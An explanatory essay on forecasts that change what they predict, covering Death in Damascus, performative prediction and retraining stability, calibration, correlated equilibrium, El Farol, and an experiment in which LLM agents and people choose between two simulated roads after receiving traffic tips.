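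Causal decision theory, which Gibbard and Harper defend, ranks options by what they would cause. The man's choice can't alter a book written weeks ago, so he needs to estimate which city it already lists. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* shows how a simple version of the theory goes wrong here. Suppose the man had thought there was only a 0.01% chance that he would leave for Aleppo. After Death speaks, he gives Damascus a 99.99% chance of being the fatal city, so he flees. But he based that estimate on expecting to stay, and it stops being reasonable once he decides to leave. The resort makes the same mistake if it publishes 80,000, a figure that is right only while nobody expects a crowd.

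Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good it would be to learn that the person had chosen them. By this measure both cities are equally bad, so the man chooses the one where he will be more comfortable on his last day.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An option is ratifiable if a person who had finally decided on it, and treated that decision as evidence, would still think no other option better. The test separates the decision from the act, so a man who has decided on Aleppo can still ask what would happen if he stayed in Damascus. He would have a 99% chance of dying in Aleppo and only a 1% chance in Damascus, so Aleppo is not ratifiable, and Damascus fails for the same reason. A ratifiable option is like a fixed point, because no other option looks better once the person has chosen it. The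 man has no ratifiable option as long as he must pick a city outright.

He might toss a fair coin instead. If whoever wrote the book could foresee the toss but not how the coin would land, the man has a 50% chance of survival whichever city the book names. Tossing the coin is also ratifiable. If deciding to toss gives him no reason to think the book is more likely to name one city than the other, he would do no better by going straight to either.

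Tossing a coin works only if the coin is harder to predict than the man. If the predictions cover the coin too, he still dies 99% of the time. When the coin lands on Aleppo, he again has strong evidence that Aleppo is fatal and wishes he could stay in Damascus.

Merely feeling undecided helps even less. Suppose the man comes to think each city is equally likely to be fatal, and someone offers him a $1 ticket that pays $10 if he survives. The ticket seems to him to be worth $5. But if the predictions are right 99% of the time, he has only a 1% chance of surviving, so the ticket is worth ten cents.

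In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Haim Gaifman (1999) draws an analogy with the logic of truth and argues for a principle that rules out this kind of circular, paradoxical reasoning about one's own choice.

Death's warning is also a public prediction, and for some people a true warning may be impossible. An Alignment Forum page, also called *Death in Damascus*, gives the example of someone who would die in Damascus if nobody warned him, but would flee to Aleppo and survive if warned. Death can't truthfully tell this person that he will die tomorrow. Under logical decision theory, an approach the page describes, the analysis therefore begins with how Death decides whom to speak to.

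### What the forecaster has to know

Most audiences are not trying to defeat the forecaster, and many respond smoothly enough for the 1954 theorem to apply. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) argued that at least one correct public prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. The remaining objections are that a forecaster might not be able to find it and that it might not be the only one.

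To calculate the correct figure, the forecaster has to know the response function, including how many people will believe the forecast. Suppose only half of the resort's audience trusts it, so that 80 − 0.25f thousand people come. The forecast of 53,300 would then draw about 66,700 people, and the correct forecast would be 64,000. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's model has a different correct forecast for each way suppliers might form their expectations, and that a forecaster may never learn which one applies.

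Palacio-Vera cites work from 1964 by Rothschild, who added public forecasts to a model of farm prices that swing up and down before they settle. The swings died away when the forecasts were perfect, but imperfect forecasts kept the price from ever reaching equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for optimism about self-defeating advice. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. When there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible, so the main obstacle is credibility.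 The result for hermits depends on people being able to learn from their mistakes, which is easier on a daily commute than before a single election.

The number of correct forecasts also depends on how people respond. If a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, as at the resort, R(f) − f falls as f rises and can equal 0 only once, so a smooth self-defeating response has exactly one fixed point.

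When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose 5% of a bank's customers withdraw their money when the forecast is 20% or lower, 95% withdraw it when the forecast is 80% or higher, and the share rises linearly in between. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would all come true. A forecaster judged only on accuracy could publish any of them, although 95% would probably destroy the bank and 5% would probably save it. This choice matters a great deal for advisers with large audiences.

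A proof that a correct forecast exists does not show how to find it. Perdomo notes that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon left that problem open. A resort manager who doesn't know that each extra thousand visitors in the forecast keeps 500 people away can't calculate the correct forecast, and has to learn it from the crowds that earlier forecasts produced.

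## Models retrained on a world they have changed

The resort manager can learn from earlier crowds by publishing each count as the next forecast. Companies do much the same with predictive models. A bank fits a model to its records of past borrowers, uses it to set interest rates, and fits it again when new records come in. Engineers call this retraining and usually treat it as a way to keep up with changes the model didn't cause.

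The model can also help cause the change. If it rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example in the paper that founded performative prediction. This branch of machine learning studies predictions that change the data used to judge them.

### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z, for example by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. The risk is the average loss over data from a source D:

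Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D

In performative prediction the source depends on the model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that arise once model θ is in use. It extends the response function from a single outcome to a whole population, including people's features as well as their outcomes. A bank's model, for instance, can affect both whether people repay and what they put on their application forms. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the data that its own use produces:

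PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from its own use better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. In symbols, the stable model θ_PS and the optimal model θ_PO satisfy

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the first line the data stay fixed while we compare models. In the second, each model faces its own data.

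At the resort, a forecast of 53,300 visitors is both stable and optimal because it leaves no error. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when even the best forecast leaves some error. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, but a video platform is easier to picture. Suppose the platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts that more visitors will finish them, and this raises the share who do. For a popular kind of video, that share is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. For an unpopular kind, it is 30% minus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction falls below 50%. The table compares three models on the popular kind.

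| Model | Predicted chance of finishing | Actual chance once in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before any predictions | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though it overstates the chance by ten percentage points. The overstatement leads more visitors to finish the video, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

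A platform can check stability by collecting data while a model is in use and seeing whether any other model fits them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them. Checking optimality is harder because it requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

### Learning and steering

A model can therefore achieve a low performative risk in two ways. If φ (phi) is the model now in use, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts:

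PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part measures how poorly the new model fits present data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets measures how much the risk changes when the new model shifts the data, and reducing that is steering.

Suppose the video platform uses the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. On present data, the switch would raise the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.197, so an engineer who tested the new model only on that data would reject it. But using the new model would also change the data, which would lower the error by 0.027, to 0.170.

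### When retraining settles down

Retraining only ever does the learning part. Each new model fits the data that the previous one produced, then changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this process reaches a stable model if the data do not react too strongly. Their condition involves three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the limit on how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, measured by the average distance that cases would have to move to turn the old data into the new.
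- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds,

distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × distance at the start

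To see why, take two models that differ by a distance d.

1. Replacing one with the other shifts the data by at most εd.
2. That shift changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd.
3. Since the loss curves by at least γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ.

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining on the two sets of data therefore produces two models that are closer together than the original pair. Repeated retraining then converges to the same model from any starting model.

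At the resort, the loss is (y − f)², where f is the forecast and y the number of visitors, both in thousands. Its slope is 2(f − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of f or y, so γ and β are both 2 and the limit γ/β is 1. The response is y = 80 − 0.5f, so the sensitivity is 0.5, which is below the limit. Each round of retraining therefore halves the forecast's distance from the stable figure of 53.3. A forecast that starts at 80 is about 26 visitors away from that figure after ten rounds.

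Retraining fails if the response is steeper, such as 125 − 1.5f. A forecast of 50 would still come true, but the sensitivity of 1.5 is above the limit. A manager who starts at 60 gets 35, 72.5, 16.25 and then 100.6, a forecast so high that nobody comes. The manager then forecasts an empty beach, 125,000 people turn up, and the forecasts alternate between 0 and 125,000 from then on.

Whether repeated retraining settles depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on sensitivity. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. The stable model is θ = 0. If θ starts slightly above 0, then y is slightly positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round gives θ = 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two. This happens however small ε is, because the loss is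 a straight line in θ, and a tiny shift in the data can move its lowest point from one end to the other.

They also used real credit records to simulate a bank that scores loan applicants. The simulated applicants altered features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted very strongly. This agrees with the theorem, but it is not evidence about real applicants, because the researchers chose how the simulated ones would react.

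When sensitivity (ε) is low, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. When people react strongly, this bound is large, so the stable model may be far from the optimal one.

### Coping with strong reactions

The manager whose forecasts swing out of control already has enough information to stop the swings. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that when the outcome is a linear function of the forecast, two rounds of retraining are enough to find that function. Here the forecast fell from 60 to 35 thousand and the number of visitors then rose from 35 to 72.5 thousand, so each extra thousand in the forecast keeps 37.5/25 = 1.5 thousand people away. Since a forecast of 60 thousand brought 35 thousand visitors, a forecast of 0 would have brought 35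 + 1.5 × 60 = 125 thousand. An accurate forecast f, in thousands, must satisfy f = 125 − 1.5f, so the manager can publish 50 thousand.

This works only if the response stays the same between the two rounds. If the resort had become more popular in the meantime, the manager would mistake part of the growth for a reaction to the forecast.

Another remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ (delta), the resort's retraining rule becomes

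next forecast = (125 − 1.5f)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 1, the forecasts (in thousands) go from 60 to 17.5, 49.4 and 25.5, and settle at 35.7. That figure is too low, since publishing it would bring 71,400 people. But the manager can correct for the penalty by multiplying the forecast by (1 + δ + 1.5)/(1 + 1.5) = 1.4, which gives 50.

Hardt also applies the method to self-fulfilling predictions, such as a platform's forecasts of how long people will watch a video. If each extra minute in the forecast adds more than a minute of viewing, retraining without a penalty pushes the forecasts up without limit. A large enough penalty makes them converge, and they end up proportional to the videos' quality as long as quality has some effect on viewing.

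That result assumes that the platform has the same influence on every video. Suppose people would watch one video for 6 minutes and another for 5 based on quality alone, and each minute in the forecast adds 0.2 minutes of viewing to the first and 0.5 to the second. Without a penalty, the stable forecasts are 6/(1 − 0.2) = 7.5 minutes and 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 minutes. The worse video ranks first, and all the new data are consistent with that ranking.

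### Forecasts chosen at random

There may be no stable forecast if the response changes abruptly at a threshold. In the river example, the authority opens its relief channel when the forecast flood risk reaches 50%. A forecast of 70% therefore lowers the actual risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves it at 70%. Retraining on these outcomes makes the forecast alternate between 10% and 70% indefinitely.

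Thresholds like this are common in public policy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and so prevents them. Some schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

Writing alone in 2025, Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always produce calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the response jumps, if it may choose between forecasts at random. Suppose the river forecaster publishes 49% two-thirds of the time and 51% the rest of the time. The authority leaves the channel closed after the lower figure and opens it after the higher one, so floods occur

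(2/3 × 70%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 50% of the time

The average forecast is 49.7%, and a slight change in the proportions would make the two match exactly.

Neither figure is right by itself, though. Floods follow 70% of the forecasts of 49% and only 10% of the forecasts of 51%. Whether such a forecaster counts as calibrated depends on how finely we check. Perdomo requires that

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection

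where x stands for a person's features, p is the forecast, y is the outcome, and ε is now the permitted error. The simplest test sets c to 1 every time and asks only whether forecasts and outcomes have the same average. A forecaster could pass it by switching between 0% and 100%. Other tests give more weight to certain groups of people or to certain ranges of forecasts.

The guarantee covers tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, so they treat forecasts similarly when they are close enough together, as 49% and 51% may be. Residents who round both figures to 50% will find the forecasts accurate. An official who sorts the records by exact figure will find that 49% means danger and may start opening the channel at that forecast, which changes the response the forecaster had learned.

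One method that Perdomo uses, an existing algorithm called K29, keeps a running record of its errors. Leaving aside people's features, it calculates for each possible forecast p

S(p) = sum over past forecasts of (similarity to p) × (outcome − past forecast)

If S(p) is positive, similar forecasts have tended to be too low. The method then follows three rules:

1. If S(1) is 0 or more, forecast 1.
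2. Otherwise, if S(0) is 0 or less, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, find a p between 0 and 1 where S(p) = 0, so that past errors on similar forecasts cancel out.

The third rule relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 proof did. That proof required the public to respond continuously, but the rule requires only a continuous measure of similarity, which the forecaster chooses. The rules stop new errors from building up on old ones, whatever the outcomes are. After n cases the forecaster stops learning and, for each new person, picks one of its n past forecasting rules at random. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

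For ten tests and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case limits, so actual errors may be much smaller. Even so, the guarantee is more useful to a large school district or an online platform than to a resort with a few holiday weekends a year.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the approach to models that change people's features as well as their outcomes. They consider any learning method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model chosen with hindsight on the same data. Picking at random among the models that such a method has produced gives a mixture that is approximately stable, however people respond. But when sensitivity is above the limit γ/β, the general problem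 of finding a single stable model is as hard as finding equilibria in games, for which no fast method is known.

Ordinary retraining has no regret in many settings if it uses all past data rather than just the latest batch. On the river, a forecaster who starts at 70% and then publishes the average of all past flood rates gets 10%, 40%, 50%, 40%, 46% and 50%. The forecasts approach 50% and the channel stays closed two-thirds of the time, which is nearly the same mixture as choosing between 49% and 51% at random. Averaging all past crowds also makes the resort manager's forecasts converge. With the response 125 − 1.5f, they go from 60 to 35, 53.8, 50.6 and 50.2. However, old data make a forecaster slower to notice when the world changes for other reasons.

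### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A calibrated forecast can still be almost useless. Perdomo gives the example of an event whose probability always differs from the published forecast p by one percentage point. The probability is p + 1% if p is 50% or less, and p − 1% if p is higher.

No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches evenly between 50% and a figure just above it is calibrated. The event then happens half the time, so the average squared error is about 0.25, which is roughly the highest that any forecast could produce here. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would give an average squared error of 0.01, the lowest possible.

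Retraining leads to the same bad result. A forecaster who starts with a forecast of 0% sees the event happen 1% of the time and raises the forecast to 1%. The event then happens 2% of the time, and so on. After fifty rounds the forecast reaches 50%, and from then on it alternates between 50% and 51%. Each of those fifty rounds corrects an error of one percentage point, but together they raise the squared error from 0.01 to 0.25.

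The example is artificial, but the problem is general. Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass suitable calibration tests are also performatively stable. Calibration therefore has the same weakness as stability, because it compares forecasts only on the data they have already produced. Low error doesn't determine which forecast to publish either. In this example, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, just as several forecasts of the bank run could come true.

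### What the theory assumes

The basic theory assumes that a model produces the same data whatever came before it, and that people have finished reacting before anyone retrains it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works. A bank that retrains after a few months could mistake a temporary success for a stable one.

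Researchers handle such delays by letting the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model. In one version, only a fixed share of people respond in each round, which can make retraining more stable. Suppose the crowd at the resort moves only halfway towards 125 − 1.5f each weekend, and the manager publishes the previous weekend's figure. Starting from 60, the next three crowds are 47.5, 50.6 and 49.8, whereas the swings grew under the same rule when everyone reacted at once.

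An organisation can also choose how often to release a new version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare updating the public model after every new case with improving it privately on many cases first. Frequent releases work well when people react weakly to the model. Waiting works better when they react strongly, but usually requires more data.

In the basic theory, people can react to a model's exact parameters, which they rarely know. Izzo and colleagues, whom Kehrenberg and colleagues quote, think such reactions are unlikely "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". In newer versions, people can react only to the predictions they see.

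Perdomo's guarantee also assumes that each person's outcome can depend on that person's features and forecast, but not on what the model tells other people. This is reasonable for pupils if a school has enough tutors for everyone who needs one. It fails for a navigation app that gives each driver a separate forecast, because a driver's travel time depends on where the app sends other drivers. Farina and Perdomo's result does apply to the app, because it allows the data to depend on the whole model.

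Several organisations may also make predictions about the same people. Suppose two websites forecast the crowd at the resort, and each extra thousand in either forecast keeps 750 people away. If one website never changes its forecast, the other can retrain safely, because its sensitivity is only 0.75. If both retrain on the same crowds, their effects add up to 1.5 and the forecasts swing more widely with each retraining. Each organisation could test its own model, find it safe, and still help to cause the instability. Some models of competing forecasters become chaotic, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, while others settle into an equilibrium when the loss functions are suitable.

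In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) list other extensions of the theory. These cover competing forecasters who may report dishonestly, hospitals that train a shared model on separate records, and people who learn from a model that is also learning from them. Researchers have also adapted the theory to time-series forecasting, deep learning, and systems that learn by trial and error in an environment that reacts to them.

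Organisations often see only part of the data they need. A lender has repayment data only for people it gave loans to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the framework to such gaps. A company may see how its app's existing users respond but know nothing about people who haven't joined. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find that in the worst case existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

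The largest gap is in real-world evidence. To measure a distribution map, researchers would have to deploy many models and record how people reacted to each, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built such a dataset. Most experiments instead add an invented reaction to real records, as the bank simulation did. The theorems give a limit on how strongly people can react before retraining fails, but for most real systems nobody has measured the actual reaction.

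## Route advice that is right for one driver and wrong for all

Drivers' reactions to advice are easier to measure than loan applicants'. A researcher can have people or AI agents choose between two simulated roads, send them a message and count how many take each road. Game theory also provides a test of whether route advice is still right when drivers follow it.

### Advice that everyone does best to follow

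The game theorist Robert Aumann laid the basis for the test in papers of 1974 and 1987, which Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review. A mediator picks a plan that gives every player an action, possibly at random, and tells each player only their own part. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if it meets the obedience condition, which requires that each person does best by following the advice, given that the others follow theirs. In symbols, for every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

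sum of p(a, others) × u(a, others) ≥ sum of p(a, others) × u(b, others)

where "others" stands for the advice given to everyone else, p is the probability of each combination of advice, u is player i's payoff, and each sum runs over everything the others might have been told. The left side measures what the player gets by obeying, and the right side what the player would get by choosing b while everyone else obeys.

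In the two-road example, sending 20 of the 70 drivers on A to B passes, because the roads are then equally fast and nobody gains by disobeying. Sending all 70 fails. The advice also has to suit the drivers who stay on A, so sending 19 narrowly fails too. The 51 left on A take 60.8 minutes, and any one of them could get to work in 60 by switching to B.

A real service could not hit the right number every morning, but it doesn't need to. Suppose it advises all 100 drivers afresh each day and chooses at random who goes where. On half of the mornings it sends 45 to B and on the other half 55, and drivers can't tell which kind of morning it is. A driver who hears "take B" has a 55% chance of being among 55 cars there, simply because more people hear that advice on the busier mornings. The expected times are

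obeying: 0.55 × 64 + 0.45 × 56 = 60.4 minutes

disobeying: 0.55 × 56.8 + 0.45 × 64.8 = 60.4 minutes

The same holds for a driver who hears "take A", so the plan narrowly passes. If the service instead swings between 40 and 60, a driver who follows its advice needs 61.6 minutes, and one who takes the other road needs 59.2.

Drivers may also have reason to follow advice given privately but not the same advice given publicly. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, with payoffs that Forges and Ray take from a laboratory game. If both push ahead, they get 2 points each. If one pushes ahead and the other yields, they get 17 and 11 respectively. If both yield, they get 14 each. A mediator picks with equal probability among the three plans that avoid a clash, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to push ahead knows that the other will yield, and gets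 17 by obeying rather than 14. A driver told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to push ahead or yield, and expects 12.5 points from yielding and 9.5 from pushing ahead. So both obey. But if the mediator announces the whole plan and it tells both to yield, either driver can gain 3 points by pushing ahead while the other yields.

People often follow such advice, but far from always. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which players followed about 75% of recommendations that met the obedience condition and 53% of those that didn't. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, found much higher rates on simulated roads. They analysed the choices of 33 students, who each chose among three routes 100 times. The students were shown recommendations that met the condition, along with a rating that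 summarised earlier participants' reviews of the advice. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and students nearly always followed the recommendation. But Zhu and Savla had encouraged this by telling students to follow the advice more often when its rating was higher and paying them extra for choosing as earlier participants had. The other drivers were also simulated. The result shows that trust in sound advice can last, but it is weaker evidence about whether ordinary commuters would come to trust it unprompted.

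### The bar that nobody can forecast for everybody

A mediator can meet the obedience condition by telling different people different things, which is impossible when everyone relies on the same forecast. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, showed this problem with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. In Arthur's version, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. Each person knows only how many came in past weeks. They go if they expect fewer than 60 people and stay home if they expect more.

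If everyone believes the forecast, all 100 people come when it is below 60 and nobody comes when it is above 60. Their response changes abruptly at a threshold, like the river authority's. Only a forecast of exactly 60 might come true, because it gives nobody a reason either to go or to stay home.

No forecasting rule avoids the problem if everyone uses it. Suppose 35 people came last week. If everyone expects the same number as last week, all 100 come this week, nobody comes the next, and all 100 come the week after. Another of Arthur's rules subtracts last week's attendance from 100, which gives a forecast of 65. If everyone uses that rule, the bar is empty this week. The next forecast is then 100, so the bar stays empty for good, even though anyone who went would enjoy the evening. Arthur concluded that "expectations will be forced to differ".

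Arthur then simulated people whose expectations did differ. He made up several dozen forecasting rules, gave each of the 100 agents a random handful, and had each agent act on whichever of its rules had the best record so far. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged 60. On average, 60% of the rules in use forecast attendance below 60 and 40% forecast attendance above it, though individual agents kept changing rules. Arthur explains this balance as self-correction. If 70% of the rules in use forecast attendance above 60 for a while, only about 30 people come, which improves the record of rules that forecast about 30 and brings them back into use.

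Challet shows in *Shedding light on El Farol* that attendance settles around the bar's capacity even when the agents are simple automata that cannot reason. Zambrano treats the problem as a game and finds that in equilibrium people choose at random, which helps to explain why attendance in Arthur's simulation looked random even though nothing in the simulation was. The agents do need to differ from one another, and Arthur ensured this by giving them different rules. He left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents had the same set.

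### A warning that filled one road

Ezaki and colleagues came close to testing that case in 2026. They simulated the two roads with 50 AI agents. Each agent was a separate call to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. Every simulated morning, each agent received the rules, a traffic broadcast, and its own routes and travel times from the previous five days, and then chose a road. They compared four broadcasts, running each one ten times for 60 simulated days.

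| Broadcast | Share of agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Mean travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Both roads' travel times from the day before | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would switch | 4% | 95 |

An even split would give 60 minutes, and 50 drivers who each tossed a coin would average 60.8.

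The agents did badly even when nobody advised them. In one run without a broadcast, 29 agents took one road on the second day and 21 took the other. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the others stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. The crowd kept switching roads almost every morning. The bare tip brought the agents closest to balance because only about half of them followed it.

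Adding one sentence undid this. It said that many drivers "are expected to see this same information and switch", so the recommended road might become congested. About 96% of the agents then used the same road. At a typical split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, but would have taken 26.4 if it alone had switched.

The tip was correct every morning, since the road it named was nearly empty. The warning's forecast was wrong every morning because the agents acted on it and hardly anyone switched. The warning also implied that drivers should keep off the named road. That is sensible advice for one driver if the others rush there, but bad advice once all of them have heard it. It defeats itself in the same way as the original tip to take road B, except that the crowd ends up on the other road.

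Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs that included the warning to day 100, and the mistake persisted in every one. In smaller groups of 20, agents switched after only 3% of their slow days, and the few that reached the fast road almost always went back the next morning. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons fit the pattern, but they are model output and may not show how the model reached its choice.

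The agents' behaviour followed the current message more than habit. When the researchers replaced the warning with plain travel times on day 31, between 86% and 98% of agents changed roads that morning, and the jam moved to the other road. Travel times then fell to 67–74 minutes over the next few days. In the opposite experiment, the warning replaced travel times, and no agent took the less crowded road on the first morning. The replacement changed the message's numbers as well as the warning, so these tests can't show what removing the warning sentence alone would do.

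Better information was not always better, either. Adding the previous day's travel times to the bare tip raised the mean from 64 minutes to 80, because 82% of agents now followed the tip and the crowd swung back and forth. Adding the same figures to the warning lowered the mean from 95 to 86, because a few more agents were willing to try the empty road. An exact formula accounts for both results:

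mean travel time = 60 + 160 × [(average share following the tip − ½)² + variance of that share]

The first term grows when the audience leans steadily towards one choice, and the second grows when it swings between extremes. Advice does well on this measure only if about half of the audience follows it and that share stays steady from day to day.

### Warning some of the agents, and trying other models

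Ezaki and colleagues also gave the warning to some agents while the rest received travel times. In groups of 20, the mean was 71 minutes with no warnings, 65 when 5 agents received one, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. A little of the warning helped because the two messages pushed in opposite directions. About 69.5% of agents with travel times chose the less crowded road, against 3.8% of agents with the warning. If 30% receive the warning, the share that chooses that road should be

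0.7 × 69.5% + 0.3 × 3.8% = 49.8%

This calculation roughly identifies the best mixture but overestimates how evenly it splits the agents between the roads. With 5 agents warned, it predicts that the busier road will carry about 53% of the agents on average, but the actual figure was about 64%. One reason may be that mixing the two groups changed how each behaved.

The warning made every model tested less likely to take the recommended road, unless the model was already avoiding it, but the damage varied widely. The share following the tip fell from 26% to 13% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mean travel time rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively because, although the agents favoured one choice more heavily, their choices also varied less from day to day. Neither model met the researchers' criterion for locking onto a single road,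 which required a lasting majority on one road and little switching.

Letting a model reason before it answered gave mixed results. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 with a low setting and 74.7 with a medium one. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did poorly at its default setting, which includes reasoning. It locked onto one road in all ten runs, and the bare tip was enough to cause this. The mean was 92.4 minutes with the tip and 89.5 with the warning. In one run with the tip, 88% of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers' reactions, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini, but considering those reactions doesn't help if every copy of the model reaches the same conclusion.

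Some of this may come from the prompts, which all asked the agent to think about how the other drivers might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged second-guessing. Their game was also simple, with two identical roads and feedback after every trip, and they did not test groups that combined different models.

### People on the same roads

People given the same messages did not crowd onto one road. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants online and put them in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter journeys. The mean journey took 62.0 minutes in the groups that received travel times and 61.8 in those that received the tip and warning. Twenty drivers who each chose a road by tossing a coin would average 62.0. Matching groups of GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

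The participants as a group did no better than if they had flipped coins, but their individual choices were not random. Some followed the tip on most days and others usually avoided it, and these tendencies lasted into the second half of the session. Under both messages, the followers and avoiders roughly balanced out, and an average of 51% of participants chose the less crowded road. By contrast, 98 of 100 AI agents given the warning followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days. The comparison is loose because the researchers ran the human and AI groups at different times and paid only the people for fast journeys.

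Another 240 people shared the roads with AI-controlled drivers, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew some drivers were AI-controlled, but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's mean time (minutes) | Agents' mean time (minutes) | Group mean (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The share of people who followed the tip rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, so the observed times were close to the best the people could achieve against agents who behaved like this. The people seem to have learned from their own journeys rather than by working out who the other drivers were.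 When asked afterwards what share of the group was AI, they guessed between 63% and 69% on average, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

The group mean of 71 minutes is much better than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but it obscures how much worse the agents did than the people. If the agents had been driving on behalf of clients, the clients would have lost 20 minutes compared with an even split, and the people who chose for themselves would have gained more than 16. Ezaki and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about real delegation, since their agents had no clients. They also filled the places for people in order of arrival, so groups with more people tended to fill first, which makes it harder to attribute every difference between the groups to the number of agents.

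### Why similar decision rules matter

The trouble on these roads comes from many drivers using nearly the same rule. Suppose each of N drivers takes the recommended road with the same probability q, independently of the rest. The formula above then becomes

mean travel time = 60 + 160 × [(q − ½)² + q(1 − q)/N]

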